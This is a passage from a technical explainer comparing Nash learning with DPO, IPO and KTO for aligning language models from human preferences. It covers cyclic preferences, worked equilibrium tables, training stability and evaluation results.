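The game can also change the result when the preferences contain no cycle. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the equilibrium policy produces only that response, regardless of which other responses are available. In Xing's example, it would always produce A.

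Developers usually add the KL penalty to the game, and the equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

This is IPO's solution with the sampling distribution $\mu$ replaced by the policy itself. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) connect the two methods by proving that this equilibrium is also the solution of their Online IPO, which draws both responses from the current policy throughout training.

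The table compares the methods on Xing's example, in which judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The calculations use these rounded percentages as exact values, with a uniform reference policy, uniform sampling for DPO and IPO, and a penalty of 0.1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| IPO | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Nash learning | 62% | 30% | 7% |

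Only Nash learning puts the majority's favourite first. With a penalty above about 0.71, it would also favour B, because the equilibrium would stay close to the uniform reference policy, and B beats that policy more often than the majority's favourite does.

### What Nash learning still assumes

Nash learning does not assume additivity or transitivity, but it needs preference probabilities for the pairs of responses that arise in training. Human judges can't label every pair, so developers train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. For a set of 100 responses, the model has to learn preferences for 4,950 pairs instead of the 100 scores used in Bradley-Terry, and it can't rely on additivity to estimate the pairs that nobody judged.

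Training searches for responses that beat the current policy according to the preference model, so it will find responses whose win probability the model overestimates. Coverage of the preference data therefore matters at least as much as in RLHF. Fitting the model to labels with the usual likelihood also assumes that the labels are independent.

The game also pools all the judges into one population. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, 56% of choices go to a response that one judge in ten finds offensive. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy produces that response every time, because the equilibrium depends on how often people prefer a response and not on how strongly they prefer it.

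A developer can also reintroduce Bradley-Terry by accident. If a reward model scores each response separately and the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$, the preferences are additive by construction. They therefore cannot contain cycles, and the equilibrium without a penalty is to always write the highest-scoring response.

Published implementations of Nash methods differ in whether they support general preferences. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trained with a pairwise preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compared several Nash methods and had to modify the code of one, magnetic preference optimization (MPO), to support general preferences.

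Zhou and colleagues also report that their judge, a fine-tuned Gemma model, showed non-transitive behaviour. MPO beat the reference policy 71.9% of the time and a rival method, Nash-MD, beat the same policy 72.8% of the time, yet MPO won 53.6% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. These head-to-head results rank MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy last, so they don't form a cycle. Win rates pooled over many prompts can also show this pattern when every comparison between two responses follows Bradley-Terry, so the result doesn't establish that the judge's preferences were non-additive.

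### Reaching the equilibrium

An equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it, and cyclic preferences make that harder. Chen and colleagues study repeated IPO, where each round draws its pairs from the latest policy. When each response in a cycle beats the next 70% of the time and the reference policy is fixed and uniform, the policy keeps circling the equilibrium if $\tau$, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference, is below about 0.115. Raising $\tau$ or mixing in responses from a fixed source can make the policy settle.

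They also simulated this process with preferences built from a public dataset of human ratings. For each pair among four responses, they picked a quality at random, such as helpfulness, and converted the difference in the two responses' ratings for that quality into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillation grew on the cyclic sets as the penalty weakened. Changing the quality from pair to pair makes cycles possible, but they were still rare. The cycles came from this way of constructing preferences, not from people's direct comparisons of the responses.

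Tiapkin and colleagues designed Nash Prox to make training more stable. It adds a second penalty when the policy moves away from a slowly updated average of its recent versions. In a simulated game with 100 responses and preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could fit, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, while an online version of DPO diverged.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on about 80,000 prompts. They used a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, to compare the results on prompts held out from training.

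| Opponent | Nash Prox's win rate |
|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 94.3% |
| Online IPO | 56.3% |
| Online DPO | 53.4% |

The comparison between Nash Prox and Online IPO provides little evidence about Bradley-Terry, because both methods aim for an equilibrium of the same kind of game. It mainly shows that steadier training helps. Online DPO, whose loss function is derived from Bradley-Terry, beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time and lost to Nash Prox by a small margin.

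The margins are even smaller over all the test prompts. The evaluator judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice changed with the order. If those counted as ties, Nash Prox would have a win rate of about 52% against Online DPO and 54% against Online IPO. Its advantage over DPO was much smaller on ordinary prompts than in the simulated game, which the researchers had designed to violate Bradley-Terry.

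### The methods against the assumptions

| Method | Additive log-odds | One score per response | Independently drawn pairs | One pooled population | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Needed for the scores to reproduce the preferences | Yes | Needed to read the scores as a ranking by average win rate when additivity fails | Yes | Logistic link; enough labels or regularisation for finite scores |
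| DPO | As for reward modelling | Yes, inside the policy | As for reward modelling | Yes | A policy that can express the scores; early stopping when labels are unanimous |
| IPO | No | Yes, the average win rate | Yes, or else a linear link | Yes | A sampling distribution that is worth winning against |
| KTO | No | Yes, inside the policy | No pairs needed | Yes | A shared standard of "desirable" across judges and prompts |
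| Nash learning | No, unless a scalar reward model is the judge | No, with the same exception | No, but the preference model needs good coverage | Yes | An accurate pairwise preference model; training that settles |
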